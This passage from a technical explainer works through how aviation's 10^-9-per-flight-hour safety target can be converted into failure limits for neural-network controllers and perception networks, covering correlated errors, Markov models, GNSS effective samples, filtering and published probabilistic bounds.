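The formulas use the length of the average flight, although real flights vary. This makes no difference if the risk is the same on every flight, as it is for one landing, or if it grows in proportion to flight time. It does matter when two or more independent failures must happen on the same flight. The probability of the combination then grows with a higher power of the duration. If n failures are needed and D is the duration of a flight, the true average risk is higher than the risk of the average flight by the factor:

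K_n = (average of D^n) / (average of D)^n

For a fairly realistic spread of durations, MathPages' *Regulating Risk* gives correction factors K_2, K_3 and K_4 of 1.09, 1.27 and 1.56 for two, three and four failures. These corrections are small compared with the factor of three that the FAA tolerates. They are larger when a fleet mixes very short and very long flights. If half the flights last one hour and half last nine, the average is five hours and K_2 is 1.64. Individual flights can also differ greatly in risk, which the average doesn't show. When two failures are needed, a flight four times as long as another is 16 times as risky.

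The FAA tells engineers to use a better model when the average flight gives a misleading answer. Its example is a fluid leak that becomes critical only on longer flights. For extended operations, in which an aircraft may be far from a diversion airport, engineers should assume the longest flight with the longest diversion.

#### Unrealistic start states

The limit T / r applies to episodes as they occur in service, but a tester chooses how each simulated episode begins. Suppose a controller crashes in two out of every million landings with a crosswind above 20 knots and never crashes otherwise. If half of the simulated landings have such a crosswind, the failure rate in the test is 10^-6 per landing. If only one landing in 100 has such a crosswind in service, the rate there is 2 × 10^-8. A test with only light winds would produce no failures.

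Testing difficult conditions more often than they occur is sensible, provided that the tester corrects for it afterwards by weighting each condition by its real frequency:

p = (share of landings in condition 1) × (failure rate in condition 1) + (share in condition 2) × (failure rate in condition 2) + …

Airports have long records of wind, but there may be nothing comparable for combinations of light, reflections and runway markings. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that error rates from image collections that are not random samples are highly unreliable, and that collecting more images in the same way does not help. They accept that a random sample is possible where an existing process produces the images, such as all the X-rays a hospital takes in a year, if the next year's will be similar. An airline could likewise record every approach for a year and use the recordings as start states, but they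 would represent only that airline's routes and the states in which its current pilots and autopilots leave the aircraft.

#### Failures that take longer than an episode

A controller might let the aircraft drift upwards by 3 metres a minute, in airspace where a deviation of 60 metres is dangerous. If every simulated episode lasts a minute and starts at the correct altitude, the controller passes every time. In a real flight, the aircraft would reach a dangerous altitude after 20 minutes. The formula p = T × L would convert zero failures in testing into an hourly failure rate of zero, although the true probability of failure in an hour is 1.

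The mistake is to reset the aircraft after each minute, because in flight each minute starts where the last one ended. Longer episodes would reveal this drift, but they take more computing time and could still miss a slower drift.

Another solution is to judge each episode partly by the state it ends in. The tester defines a set S of start states and treats an episode as failed if the aircraft becomes unsafe or finishes outside S. If the probability of failure is at most p from every state in S, the probability of at least one failure in n consecutive episodes is at most n × p, because each successful episode ends in a state where the same limit applies. The drifting controller would fail this test, since an episode that began near the top of S would end above it. However, the limit must hold from every state in S, which is much harder to establish by running simulations from a sample of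 start states than a limit on the average.

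## How is a rate per episode turned into a rate per decision?

The simplest way to get a limit per decision is to divide once more. With a target of 10^-9 per flight hour, a stabilising controller may fail in at most 1.7 × 10^-11 of its one-minute episodes. At 50 updates a second, each episode contains 3,000 decisions, which makes the limit 5.6 × 10^-15 per decision. Dividing the hourly target by all the decisions in an hour gives the same figure:

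10^-9 / 180,000 = 5.6 × 10^-15

A controller that met this limit would make one wrong decision in a billion flight hours. Plain division is safe under one condition, but it usually gives a limit far stricter than the aircraft needs. How much engineers can relax that limit depends mainly on whether errors occur singly or in runs.

### Why plain division is safe

Let q be the average probability that a decision is wrong, and N the number of decisions in an hour. If every closed-loop failure needs at least one wrong decision, then a failure can happen only in an hour that contains a wrong decision, so:

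P(failure) ≤ P(decision 1 wrong, or decision 2 wrong, or … decision N wrong) ≤ N × q

The second step applies the union bound, which earlier allowed us to add the failure probabilities of episodes even when they were not independent. If N × q is no more than the target, the controller meets the target even if its errors are correlated.

For some functions, the bound is close to exact. If a single output could fire an aircraft's emergency parachute, and wrong outputs came one at a time, almost every error would cause an accident. For most control tasks, the bound is much too strict because feedback lets the controller correct an isolated error. The bound also treats ten seconds of glare, with 500 wrong decisions in a row, as 500 separate chances of an accident.

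The bound also depends on how the tester defines a wrong decision. If only heading errors of more than 5 degrees count, the bound doesn't cover an aircraft that drifts off the runway through a series of half-degree errors to the left. A stricter definition would cover this case, but more of the network's decisions would then count as errors.

### When failure takes many errors in a row

Now suppose that the aircraft fails only after 25 wrong decisions in a row, which take half a second, and that one correct decision is enough to recover. If errors are independent, the probability that 25 particular decisions are all wrong is q^25. A run can start at about 180,000 points in the hour, so the union bound gives:

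180,000 × q^25 ≤ 10^-9

q ≤ (5.6 × 10^-15)^(1/25) = 0.27

By this calculation, the controller could be wrong on more than a quarter of its decisions, or 13 times a second, and still meet the target for a catastrophic condition. This limit is almost 50 trillion times higher than the one from plain division.

The result is absurd because two camera images taken a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a network that misreads one will probably misread the other. At 100 updates a second, half a second contains 50 decisions, and the same calculation allows an error rate of 0.51 per decision. It would therefore allow a worse network with a faster camera, even though a faster camera does nothing to reduce the glare.

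A simple way to include dependence is to separate how often errors start from how long they last. Let a be the probability, per decision, that a new run of errors starts, and let s be the persistence, the probability that one error is followed by another. After the first error, a run needs 24 more to reach 25, so:

180,000 × a × s^24 ≤ 10^-9

a ≤ 5.6 × 10^-15 / s^24

The mean length of a run is 1/(1 − s) decisions. Multiplying that by a gives the share of all decisions that are wrong.

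| Persistence | Mean length of a run | Share of runs that reach 25 errors | Allowed new runs per decision | Equivalent to one new run every | Share of decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 seconds | 6 × 10^-8 | 9 × 10^-8 | 60 hours | 1.9 × 10^-7 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 seconds | 0.08 | 7 × 10^-14 | 80 million hours | 7 × 10^-13 |
| 0.99 | 2 seconds | 0.79 | 7 × 10^-15 | 790 million hours | 7 × 10^-13 |

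Every row has the same target, aircraft and failure rule as the independent case, and only the dependence between errors differs. That difference lowers the allowed share of wrong decisions from 0.27 to less than one in a trillion. At a persistence of 0.99, most runs last long enough to cause a failure, so the limit on new runs is close to the limit from plain division.

Many real causes of error last longer than two seconds. Low sun on an approach might cause a network to make wrong decisions for minutes, and almost every run would then end in failure. The number of wrong decisions would hardly matter, and engineers would instead need to know how often the aircraft flies into such conditions, which is again a rate per episode.

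Measuring persistence can also mislead, because a network may have several kinds of error. Suppose 999 runs of errors in a thousand have a persistence of 0.5, and one in a thousand has a persistence of 0.99. Pooling all the errors gives a persistence of 0.52, at which about two runs in ten million would reach 25 errors. The true share is about eight in ten thousand, more than 4,000 times higher, and nearly all of those runs are ones with a persistence of 0.99.

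Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, gives conversion formulas for three kinds of failure: one error is enough, k errors must come in a row, or at least m must fall within a time window. An error here is an output that misses the right value by more than a set tolerance. All three formulas assume independence, and he keeps them out of his main method for that reason. For k errors in a row, where p is the error rate per input, his formula is:

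hourly failure rate = (N / k) × p^k

With 180,000 decisions and k = 25, this allows an error rate of 0.31 instead of 0.27, because the formula divides the hour into 7,200 separate blocks and leaves out runs that begin in one block and end in the next. With those runs included, a controller at the formula's limit would fail about 17 times as often as the target allows, even if its errors were independent. Dalla Corte also lists dependence between consecutive errors as an uncertainty in his example, a system that aligns a helicopter with a runway, and recommends measuring that dependence.

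### Twelve images of one sign

Pai works out a full conversion for the No Entry sign alert, whose loss is a minor failure condition. The fault tree allots 4 × 10^-4 per flight to missed signs, and an aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so the system may miss at most 2 × 10^-4 of the signs it encounters.

The network examines 12 images of each sign, and Pai requires six detections to confirm it. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If each image has a miss probability of 0.1 and the misses are independent, their number M follows a binomial distribution:

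P(M ≥ 7) = C(12,7) × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5 + C(12,8) × 0.1^8 × 0.9^4 + … + 0.1^12

C(12,7) = 792 is the number of ways to choose which seven of the twelve images the network misses. The first term is 4.7 × 10^-5, the second is 3.2 × 10^-6, and the others are negligible. The total is 5 × 10^-5, a quarter of the limit. The miss rate could rise to 0.124 before the total exceeded the limit.

If all 12 images succeed or fail together, taking 12 is no better than taking one. The system then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit, even though the miss rate per image is unchanged. The failure rate can be higher still, because seven missed images are enough to miss a sign. At a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the network misses 1.2 images per sign on average. If its misses always came in groups of exactly seven, it would miss 1.2/7, or 17 percent, of the signs.

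Pai knows that the images are not independent, since they are successive views of one scene and the network has no memory. He defends the assumption of independence in two ways. First, he uses it only to set the requirements, and developers must check the finished system on realistic sequences, including whether it meets the limit of 2 × 10^-4 per sign. Second, he argues that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. He concludes from this that a network that meets the requirements will also meet the safety target, even if its errors are systematic.

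The second argument fails, at least for the requirement on single images. If a tenth of all signs have faded paint, a network could miss those signs in every image and detect every other sign in every image. Its miss rate per image would be 0.1, as required, but it would fail on one sign in ten.

The first argument still holds, because a test that counted whole approaches would show that this network is too unreliable. But then safety depends on the limit per sign, and the limit per image is only a guide for designers. A developer who tested single images, which is much easier, could pass a network that was 500 times too unreliable.

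A small amount of clustering is enough to push the failure probability above the target. If the network misses every image of a share c of the signs, and its misses on the rest are independent at a rate of about 0.1, the failure probability is about c + 5 × 10^-5. To meet the target, c can be at most 1.5 × 10^-4, or one sign in 6,700. Those signs would account for only 0.15 percent of all missed images, too few to show up in the average miss rate.

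Clustering also increases the number of approaches the developers need data from. Pai calculates that they need 26,393 independent images to estimate the miss rate closely enough. Taking 12 images from each of 2,200 approaches would be enough if the images were independent, but if the 12 images from an approach always succeed or fail together, each approach supplies only one independent result and the developers need 26,393 approaches.

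*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) makes the opposite assumption for a car that brakes using repeated distance estimates. An overestimate in one frame makes an overestimate in the next more likely, so the paper recommends assuming positive dependence unless there are strong arguments against it. This would be a better default for the taxiing aircraft too.

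*The missing link* (2021) makes the step from frames to sequences a separate part of the safety argument. In its example, a car is turning left across traffic. If its perception system repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, the car may misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn into its path. A "linking expression" bounds the probability of such a sequence of errors using the probabilities of errors in single frames, and the expression can differ between driving conditions. For the No Entry signs, engineers might justify something close to the binomial formula in clear daylight, but in glare assume that all 12 images fail together.

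### Which errors lead to failure?

The calculations so far treat every wrong decision as equally harmful. The taxiing study *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* compared errors in single images with what then happened to the aircraft. A simulated Cessna taxied at 5 metres per second. A network used images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller steered using those estimates. On one runway, straying 10 metres from the centreline counted as a failure.

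The researchers worked out which starting positions would lead the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds. They then marked the positions where the network's estimate was wrong by more than a threshold, and the two sets did not match. The aircraft ran off the runway from some positions with a small error and stayed on it from some with a large error, probably because the controller corrected for the bad estimates along the way. Raising or lowering the threshold did not remove the mismatch.

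This comparison used the image at the starting position. Larger errors may have followed before the aircraft left the runway, so the comparison doesn't prove that small errors alone caused those failures.

Errors can persist in a closed loop. In one morning failure, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the controller steered towards it until the aircraft ran off the runway. At night, from the same position, the marking was too dark to see and the aircraft taxied successfully. A test on recordings of well-steered aircraft might miss this failure.

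The effect of an error depends on its direction as well as its size. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. Suppose the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians and the network's estimate is wrong by 0.2 radians. If the network estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes the pendulum the right way. If it estimates zero, the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling.

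When Corso and colleagues trained the network with an extra penalty for dangerous errors, the average time before the pendulum failed rose from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. In a simulated camera-based collision avoidance system, their methods reduced collision risk by 37 percent.

The duration of errors matters in experiments as well as in the formulas. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle that its perception system sometimes failed to detect. Collisions became less common as the detection rate rose to about 75 percent, but raising it further made no difference. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap between detections was short.

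### Modelling the errors and the aircraft together

A Markov model can represent both the errors and the aircraft's response to them. It consists of a list of states and the probability of moving from each state to every other at the next step. The next state depends only on the present one.

Suppose an aircraft can be on the centreline (position 0), one or two steps away from it, or three steps away, which is off the runway. A wrong decision moves it one step outwards and a correct one moves it a step back. Let h_0, h_1 and h_2 be the average number of decisions before it leaves the runway from each position. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, independently, then:

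h_0 = 1 + 0.01 h_1 + 0.99 h_0

h_1 = 1 + 0.01 h_2 + 0.99 h_0

h_2 = 1 + 0.99 h_1

Solving these gives h_0 = 1,000,200. This model includes partial recoveries, unlike the rule about 25 errors in a row. For example, the aircraft also leaves the runway after two wrong decisions, one correct one and two more wrong ones.

To add persistence, the model has to record both the aircraft's position and whether the last decision was wrong. In every row of the next table, 1 percent of decisions are wrong in the long run.

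| Persistence | Average number of decisions before the aircraft leaves the runway |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 800 |
| 0.9 | 1,200 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 |

Moderate persistence makes the aircraft leave the runway about a thousand times sooner. Very high persistence is less harmful, because the same number of errors falls into fewer, longer runs, and a run of 100 errors can take the aircraft off the runway only once. The failure rate therefore depends on both the error rate and persistence.

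In a realistic model, the states are ranges of position, heading and speed. Developers measure how often the network gives each answer in each state and put the results in a table called a confusion matrix. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) makes a separate probabilistic model of the network for each environmental condition, then combines it with models of the controller and the vehicle to form a Markov chain with an error state. Engineers can use software to calculate the probability of reaching that state during an episode and compare it with the limit per episode. To find a limit per decision, they can raise the error rates in the model until this probability reaches the limit per episode.

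The separate conditions matter because the next state of a Markov chain depends only on its current state. If a single confusion matrix covered all weather, the model would sample errors independently at every step, as if glare could vanish and return 50 times a second. Using separate matrices for glare and clear skies would keep the network's error rate high for as long as the glare lasts, but this works only for conditions the developers have thought of.

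The matrix entries are also estimated from limited data, and real positions vary continuously rather than falling into discrete bins. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) tries to account for uncertainty about the network in the model itself. It criticises a similar earlier method for ignoring the mismatch between the model's discrete states and continuous sensor measurements.

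### How many independent chances are there?

Satellite navigation engineers have a similar problem. Their safety requirements apply to an hour or to an approach, but a receiver calculates its position about once a second and must decide each time how far to trust it. Their solution is to estimate the effective number of independent samples:

effective number of samples = (risk over the whole interval) / (risk in one sample)

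The limit for one sample is the limit for the interval divided by the number of effective samples. That number is one if errors never change during the interval, and it equals the number of samples the receiver takes if errors are independent and rare.

*A simple and robust K-factor computation method for GNSS integrity needs* (Mimouni, Maliet and Antic, 2023) explains that the aviation standard for one type of receiver treats errors as identical for 360 seconds and then independent. *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2022) uses a more cautious method for a newer type, with one sample for each period the receiver has to raise an alarm. This is enough to catch every dangerous error, because a position error counts as dangerous only if it lasts longer than that period.

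| Assumption | Samples in a 150-second approach | Samples in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Errors identical for 360 seconds | 1 | 10 |
| One sample per alarm time | 25 | 360 to 450 |
| Every one-second sample independent | 150 | 3,600 |

Estimates of the number of effective samples vary widely from case to case. *ARAIM Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI* reports a case study with more than 1,700. *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* finds the number by simulating an hour of correlated errors many times and comparing the risk with that of a single sample. In its preliminary results, the stricter limits made the service unavailable at most about 1 percent more of the time.

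Mimouni and colleagues criticise the standard's 360 seconds as somewhat arbitrary and, for short approaches, the most optimistic choice possible. They also prove that assuming independence never underestimates the risk if position errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero and a single excessive error counts as a failure.

Whether independence is a cautious assumption depends on how errors cause harm. If one error is enough to cause a failure, clustering lowers the failure rate, because several errors fall in the same hour and cause one failure instead of several. Clustering makes failure more likely when it takes many errors together, which is why assuming independence was dangerously optimistic in the example of 25 errors in a row. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) makes a related point, that the risk in one sample and the risk in a whole operation must refer to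 matching events.

If every error a neural controller made were dangerous, and errors were identical within each six-minute period and independent between periods, an hour would contain ten effective samples. The method would then set the limit per decision at 10^-10, which is 18,000 times looser than the 5.6 × 10^-15 from plain division. The developers would need good evidence for the six-minute assumption, because a network that also made brief, isolated errors would have many more than ten chances an hour to fail.

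Being cautious is also easier in navigation. For a risk of 10^-7, assuming 25 independent samples instead of one raises the error a receiver must allow for from 5.33 to 5.88 standard deviations, which widens the safety margin around the position by only 10 percent. A neural network that classifies images has no such margin to widen, so assuming 25 times as many samples means its error rate must be 25 times lower.

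Blanch and colleagues also show why the risk in an interval need not be proportional to its length. A fault may already be present when the interval begins. If faults start at a rate R and last for an average time D, the probability of meeting one during an interval of length T is approximately:

R × (D + T)

Suppose glare that confuses a network starts once every 1,000 flight hours and lasts six minutes on average. The probability of meeting it during a 36-second episode is 1.1 × 10^-4. Multiplying the rate by the length of the episode gives only 10^-5, because it leaves out glare that began before the episode. A tester who starts every simulated episode in good conditions also leaves out these cases.

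### Filtering the network's outputs over time

In many designs, a conventional program called a filter combines each output with earlier outputs and a prediction of how the aircraft should be moving before passing the result to the controls. Cima and colleagues favour this arrangement for traffic detection. They limit the neural network to single images and leave everything that depends on time to conventional tracking software, which can prevent small errors from accumulating.

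Cima and colleagues list the usual assumptions about errors that a filter relies on: the errors average zero, their typical size is known, and an error in one image is uncorrelated with errors in the others. The standard method, the Kalman filter, is then the best linear method, and it is optimal among all methods if the errors also follow a normal distribution.

Averaging is the simplest filter and shows what correlation does. If each of n estimates has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, then:

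standard deviation of the average = σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

Suppose a camera-based network estimates the distance from the centreline with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a filter averages 25 images. The last column of the table assumes a normal distribution.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that the average is off by more than 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
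| 0 | 0.4 metres | 6 × 10^-7 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 metres | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 metres | 0.29 |
| Single image, no filter | 2 metres | 0.32 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding more images would hardly help, because averaging infinitely many would still leave a standard deviation of 1.4 metres. Averaging also spreads an isolated error over time, so an estimate that is wrong by 50 metres in one image would shift the average by 2 metres for the next half second. Engineers can reduce that effect by making the filter reject sudden jumps, but this doesn't help when the network is consistently wrong, because its estimates don't jump.

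Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of large error, which correspond roughly to low and high persistence. The first is specific to one image, and changing a single pixel might correct it. The next image is slightly different, so its error should be no larger than average, and a filter works well. The second kind occurs when the aircraft is in conditions where training data were scarce or the task is harder. The next image is taken in similar conditions, so the errors continue and violate the filter's assumptions.

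They recommend reducing the second kind as far as possible and checking for it by measuring average errors in separate parts of the operational domain.

Some filters also give more weight to outputs in which the network reports high confidence. This helps only if the confidence is accurate, meaning that outputs with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time. Cima and colleagues warn that the confidence modern networks report is often inaccurate. If a network reported high confidence throughout a patch of glare, the filter would give the most weight to outputs from unreliable images.

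## What failure probabilities have been computed for neural controllers?

Published failure probabilities for neural controllers, and for the perception networks that feed them, range from about 0.06 per encounter to 5 × 10^-15 per run. The high figure is a proved upper limit for an aircraft collision avoidance network. The low figure is an estimate for a braking car and depends on how the researchers modelled repeated errors. Comparing either figure with 10^-9 per flight hour requires knowing what it measures and the assumptions behind it.

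### A proved bound for collision avoidance

The calculation closest to a real aircraft function is in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies networks loosely modelled on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that look up their advice in a large table. A network that imitates such a table needs about a thousandth of the storage.

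Once a second, the network receives the other aircraft's relative altitude, both vertical speeds, and the time left until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. It then picks one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". Each encounter starts 40 seconds before the aircraft reach that horizontal distance. An encounter counts as a failure if it ends in a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

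The network is fixed, so all the randomness comes from how the aircraft move. Each second, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or do neither. The aircraft with the network responds one second late, and after a climb or descent advisory it accelerates the wrong way 20 percent of the time.

The inputs vary continuously, so nobody can check them one by one. Katz and colleagues instead worked in three steps:

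1. They divided the inputs into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool (software that proves which outputs a network can produce over a range of inputs) listed every possible advisory.
2. They gave a probability of 1 to every cell that counts as a near mid-air collision when the time runs out.
3. They worked backwards one second at a time, assuming the worst advisory on each cell's list and the worst cell that each random acceleration could lead to.

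In symbols, the last step is:

P(c) = max_{a ∈ A_c} Σ_i p_i × max_{c′ ∈ C_i} P(c′)

P(c) is the bound for cell c, and A_c is the list of advisories the network could give there. The i-th combination of accelerations has probability p_i and could lead to any of the cells in C_i.

Assuming the worst at every step guarantees that the bound is never too low, but it can make the bound too high to be useful. In a trial version with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the first bound was 1, which holds for any controller. Katz and colleagues then split the cells more finely in the critical regions, increasing the number of cells from 340,000 to 12 million, and the bound fell to 0.372, then 0.0305, and finally 0.0268. The network stayed the same, so the bound fell only because the analysis was less pessimistic.

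Solving the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. The bound was 0.0605 per encounter for the worst start, with both aircraft descending fast and the intruder about 660 feet below, and 0.0473 for aircraft that start in level flight.

Katz and colleagues checked the result against 1,000 simulations from various starting points and a similar calculation for the lookup table. Risk was high in much the same places under all three methods. In the level-flight comparison, the network's bound stayed close to the other two curves and never fell below them. The table's risk was only slightly lower, so much of the 6 percent probably comes from the pilots in the model rather than from the network.

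The bound is guaranteed only if the model is accurate. The model samples the pilot's response independently every second, so ten wrong responses in a row have a probability of 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, but a real pilot who misheard an advisory could easily fly the wrong way for ten seconds.

Even so, a bound that covers the whole encounter is much more useful here than the usual kind of network verification. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) gives a typical example, a proof that a network always advises climbing when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. This proof covers only single outputs, so it doesn't give the probability that the encounter ends safely.

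### Estimates for perception networks

A network that finds runways in camera images has a much lower estimated failure probability, but it is measured per image. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, estimated that the network misses the runway in 5.8 × 10^-3 of images. Xwing, the company that funded the work, was using the method to supplement its evidence for FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

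The images came from a flight simulator and varied only in approach angle and distance to the runway. Moss and colleagues assumed that angles cluster around 3 degrees and that detection matters more as the runway gets closer. They ran the network on 999 images, concentrating on likely failures, and it missed the runway in 571. They then used a statistical model to predict the result for every other combination of angle and distance, and weighted the predicted failures by how often they expected each combination to occur.

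The paper stresses that the figure depends largely on those assumed frequencies. The figure also leaves out weather, time of day and differences between airports. The misses fell into several separate regions of angle and distance, so the network could miss the runway in many consecutive images as an aircraft descends through one of those regions. The figure therefore can't be used as an independent chance of error in each image, and it is not the probability of a bad landing.

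Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, simulated how a car's perception errors lead to a crash. The car starts 15 metres behind another at 70 kilometres per hour. The car in front stops abruptly, and the car behind brakes if its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. Each run lasts five seconds, with 20 updates a second.

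Innes and Ramamoorthy estimated 5 × 10^-15 crashes per run for a simulated car, with a standard error of 4 × 10^-15. Simulated images look too different from real ones to test a detector trained on real traffic, so they replaced the detector with a small network that predicts the chance of a detection from the obstacle's type, position and orientation, and how much of it is hidden. The car never crashed in 10,000 ordinary simulations. They then ran simulations in which missed detections were made more frequent, and corrected the estimate for that change.

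The estimate is tiny because the probability of a run is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its individual images. In Innes and Ramamoorthy's illustration, a detector that misses 1 percent of images has to miss 20 in a row to cause a crash, which gives 0.01^20, or 10^-40. The earlier example of 25 consecutive errors relied on the same independence assumption, which is why a controller could be wrong 13 times a second and still meet the target. The car model is somewhat better, because the chance of a miss changes with the obstacle's position, but Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that it leaves out weather and reflections. If low sun hid the car in front for the whole of one run in a million, the crash probability would be about 10^-6, or 200 million times their estimate.

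### Certificates for a whole run

Some proofs avoid following the system step by step. They use a certificate, a function V that gives every state a danger score. To prove that a run fails with probability at most p, the score must meet three conditions:

- It is at most 1 in every start state.
- It is at least 1/p in every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches its goal or the score reaches 1/p, the average score falls at every step.

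The score starts at 1 or less and falls on average, so the probability that it reaches 1/p is at most p. Otherwise, its average would exceed 1.

For p = 10^-6, the score has to rise from 1 to a million between the start states and the unsafe ones, and a function that steep is hard to check. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network to output the logarithm of the score, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They proved a failure probability of at most 10^-6 per run for neural controllers on four two-dimensional test problems, including a pendulum and a simple collision avoidance task. The proofs took less than three minutes on average.

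A bound of 10^-9 would need a rise of 20.7, only 50% more than a bound of 10^-6 needs, though Badings and colleagues did not try it. The number of dimensions looks like the harder obstacle. They reached 10^-6 on one of two three-dimensional problems and 10^-4 on the other. On a four-dimensional problem, they reached 10^-4 in only half of their attempts. The state of a rigid aircraft has twelve dimensions, and a camera image has many thousands.

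These proofs also require an exact model of the disturbances, including a limit on their size. For an aircraft, a computed failure probability of 10^-9 could depend on gusts too rare to appear in any flight record.

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) trained a controller together with its certificate, using an existing kind of certificate for systems that move in continuous time. Their proofs worked in up to about five dimensions. For ten dimensions, they instead checked the certificate's conditions on random samples, which shows, with a stated confidence, that the conditions hold in all but a small part of the state space. The failure probability could still be large, because that part could cover only a millionth of the space and still lie across the path that every aircraft takes to the runway.

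### Bounds from sampled runs

Much of the work since 2025 uses conformal prediction, a way to set limits from past data without knowing their distribution. Researchers record many runs, score each one (by its largest perception error, for example), and sort the scores. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. The new score will therefore fall below a threshold set near the highest recorded scores with a known probability, such as 95 percent.

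In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) used thresholds of this kind to bound perception errors, then calculated every state the system could reach with errors within those bounds. One system was a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill in 90 steps, with neural networks both processing its camera images and controlling it. The other was a tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner in five seconds at ten updates a second. It used a neural network for perception but a conventional steering controller.

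The calculated states contain the whole run with a probability of at least 95 percent. For the racing car, these states stayed about 21 centimetres from the walls, so the car would hit a wall in at most 5 percent of runs. Geng and colleagues chose the 95 percent level, but they could not have chosen a failure probability near 10^-9, because their thresholds came from 1,000 to 1,500 runs and a conformal threshold for 10^-9 needs about a billion.

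*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) applied conformal prediction to a neural controller that follows a planned path. Engineers choose the failure probability they will allow, and a lower probability requires more test runs. Allowing a probability of one in a thousand, for example, requires at least 999 test runs.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, combined sampling with proof. They tested controllers that steer from camera images, including one for simulated aircraft landings. For each of N random start states, they tried to prove that the controller stays safe for a fixed number of steps, whatever image a generative network (a stand-in for the camera) might produce. Then, with confidence 1 − δ:

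failure probability ≤ (share of start states without a proof) + √[ln(2/δ) / (2N)]

With 2,000 start states and a confidence of 99.9 percent, the second term is 0.044, so the upper bound on the failure rate would be 4.4 percent even if every proof succeeded. The result also holds only if the generative network can produce something close to any image the real camera might record.

### Probability and confidence

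The formula used by Ma and colleagues contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The failure probability is the chance that a future run fails, and the confidence is the chance that a random sample of start states gives a bound that is high enough. If a thousand teams each drew 2,000 start states and used the formula with 99.9 percent confidence, we would expect at most about one team to get a bound that was too low.

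Papers label these numbers differently. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) gives a probability of 1 − α that the whole run stays inside the calculated set, and a separate confidence of 1 − δ in that statement. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026), δ itself is the confidence. The paper on path-following controllers calls 1 − δ a "confidence level", although it is the probability that the next run stays within the threshold. A "confidence level" of 99.9 percent in that sense would allow one failure in a thousand runs, which is a million times 10^-9.

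If a manufacturer claims a failure rate of at most 10^-9 per hour with 99.9 percent confidence, the high confidence gives good protection against a lucky sample but does not make failures rarer. Requiring higher confidence also weakens the bound that the same data can support. With 2,000 start states, raising the confidence from 99 to 99.9 percent increases the second term of the formula from 0.036 to 0.044.

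It also doesn't limit how wrong the bound might be in the remaining 0.1 percent of cases. Suppose a thousand aircraft types carry this claim, and 999 meet the target but one fails once every 10,000 hours. If all the types fly equally often, their average failure rate is about 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the target.

The confidence level also doesn't account for a badly chosen sample. If all 2,000 start states come from clear days, the statement may be valid for those days but provide no evidence about fog.

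The bounds from Katz et al. and Badings et al. have no confidence level because they don't depend on a sample. They hold for every start state in the model, not only on average. The remaining uncertainty, which is not quantified, is whether the model matches reality.

### How often could an aircraft face each episode?

Dividing 10^-9 by the failure probability of an episode gives the highest exposure at which the controller would meet the target.

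| Study | System, updates and episode | What varies at random | Failure probability | Kind of result | Exposure that meets 10^-9 per hour | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Collision avoidance, 1 update a second, 40-second encounter | Both aircraft's accelerations | 0.0605 per encounter | Proved under a model | One encounter in 60 million hours | No |
| Badings and colleagues | Small test problems, abstract steps, no time limit | Disturbances | 10^-6 per run | Proved under a model | One run in 1,000 hours | Yes for collision avoidance, but these are not aircraft |
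| Geng and colleagues | Hill-climbing car, 90 steps; racing car, 10 updates a second for 5 seconds | Start state and perception errors | 0.05 per run | Statistical | One run in 50 million hours | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Camera-based steering, fixed number of steps | Start state | 0.044 per run at best, from 2,000 start states | Statistical, 99.9 percent confidence | One run in 44 million hours | No |
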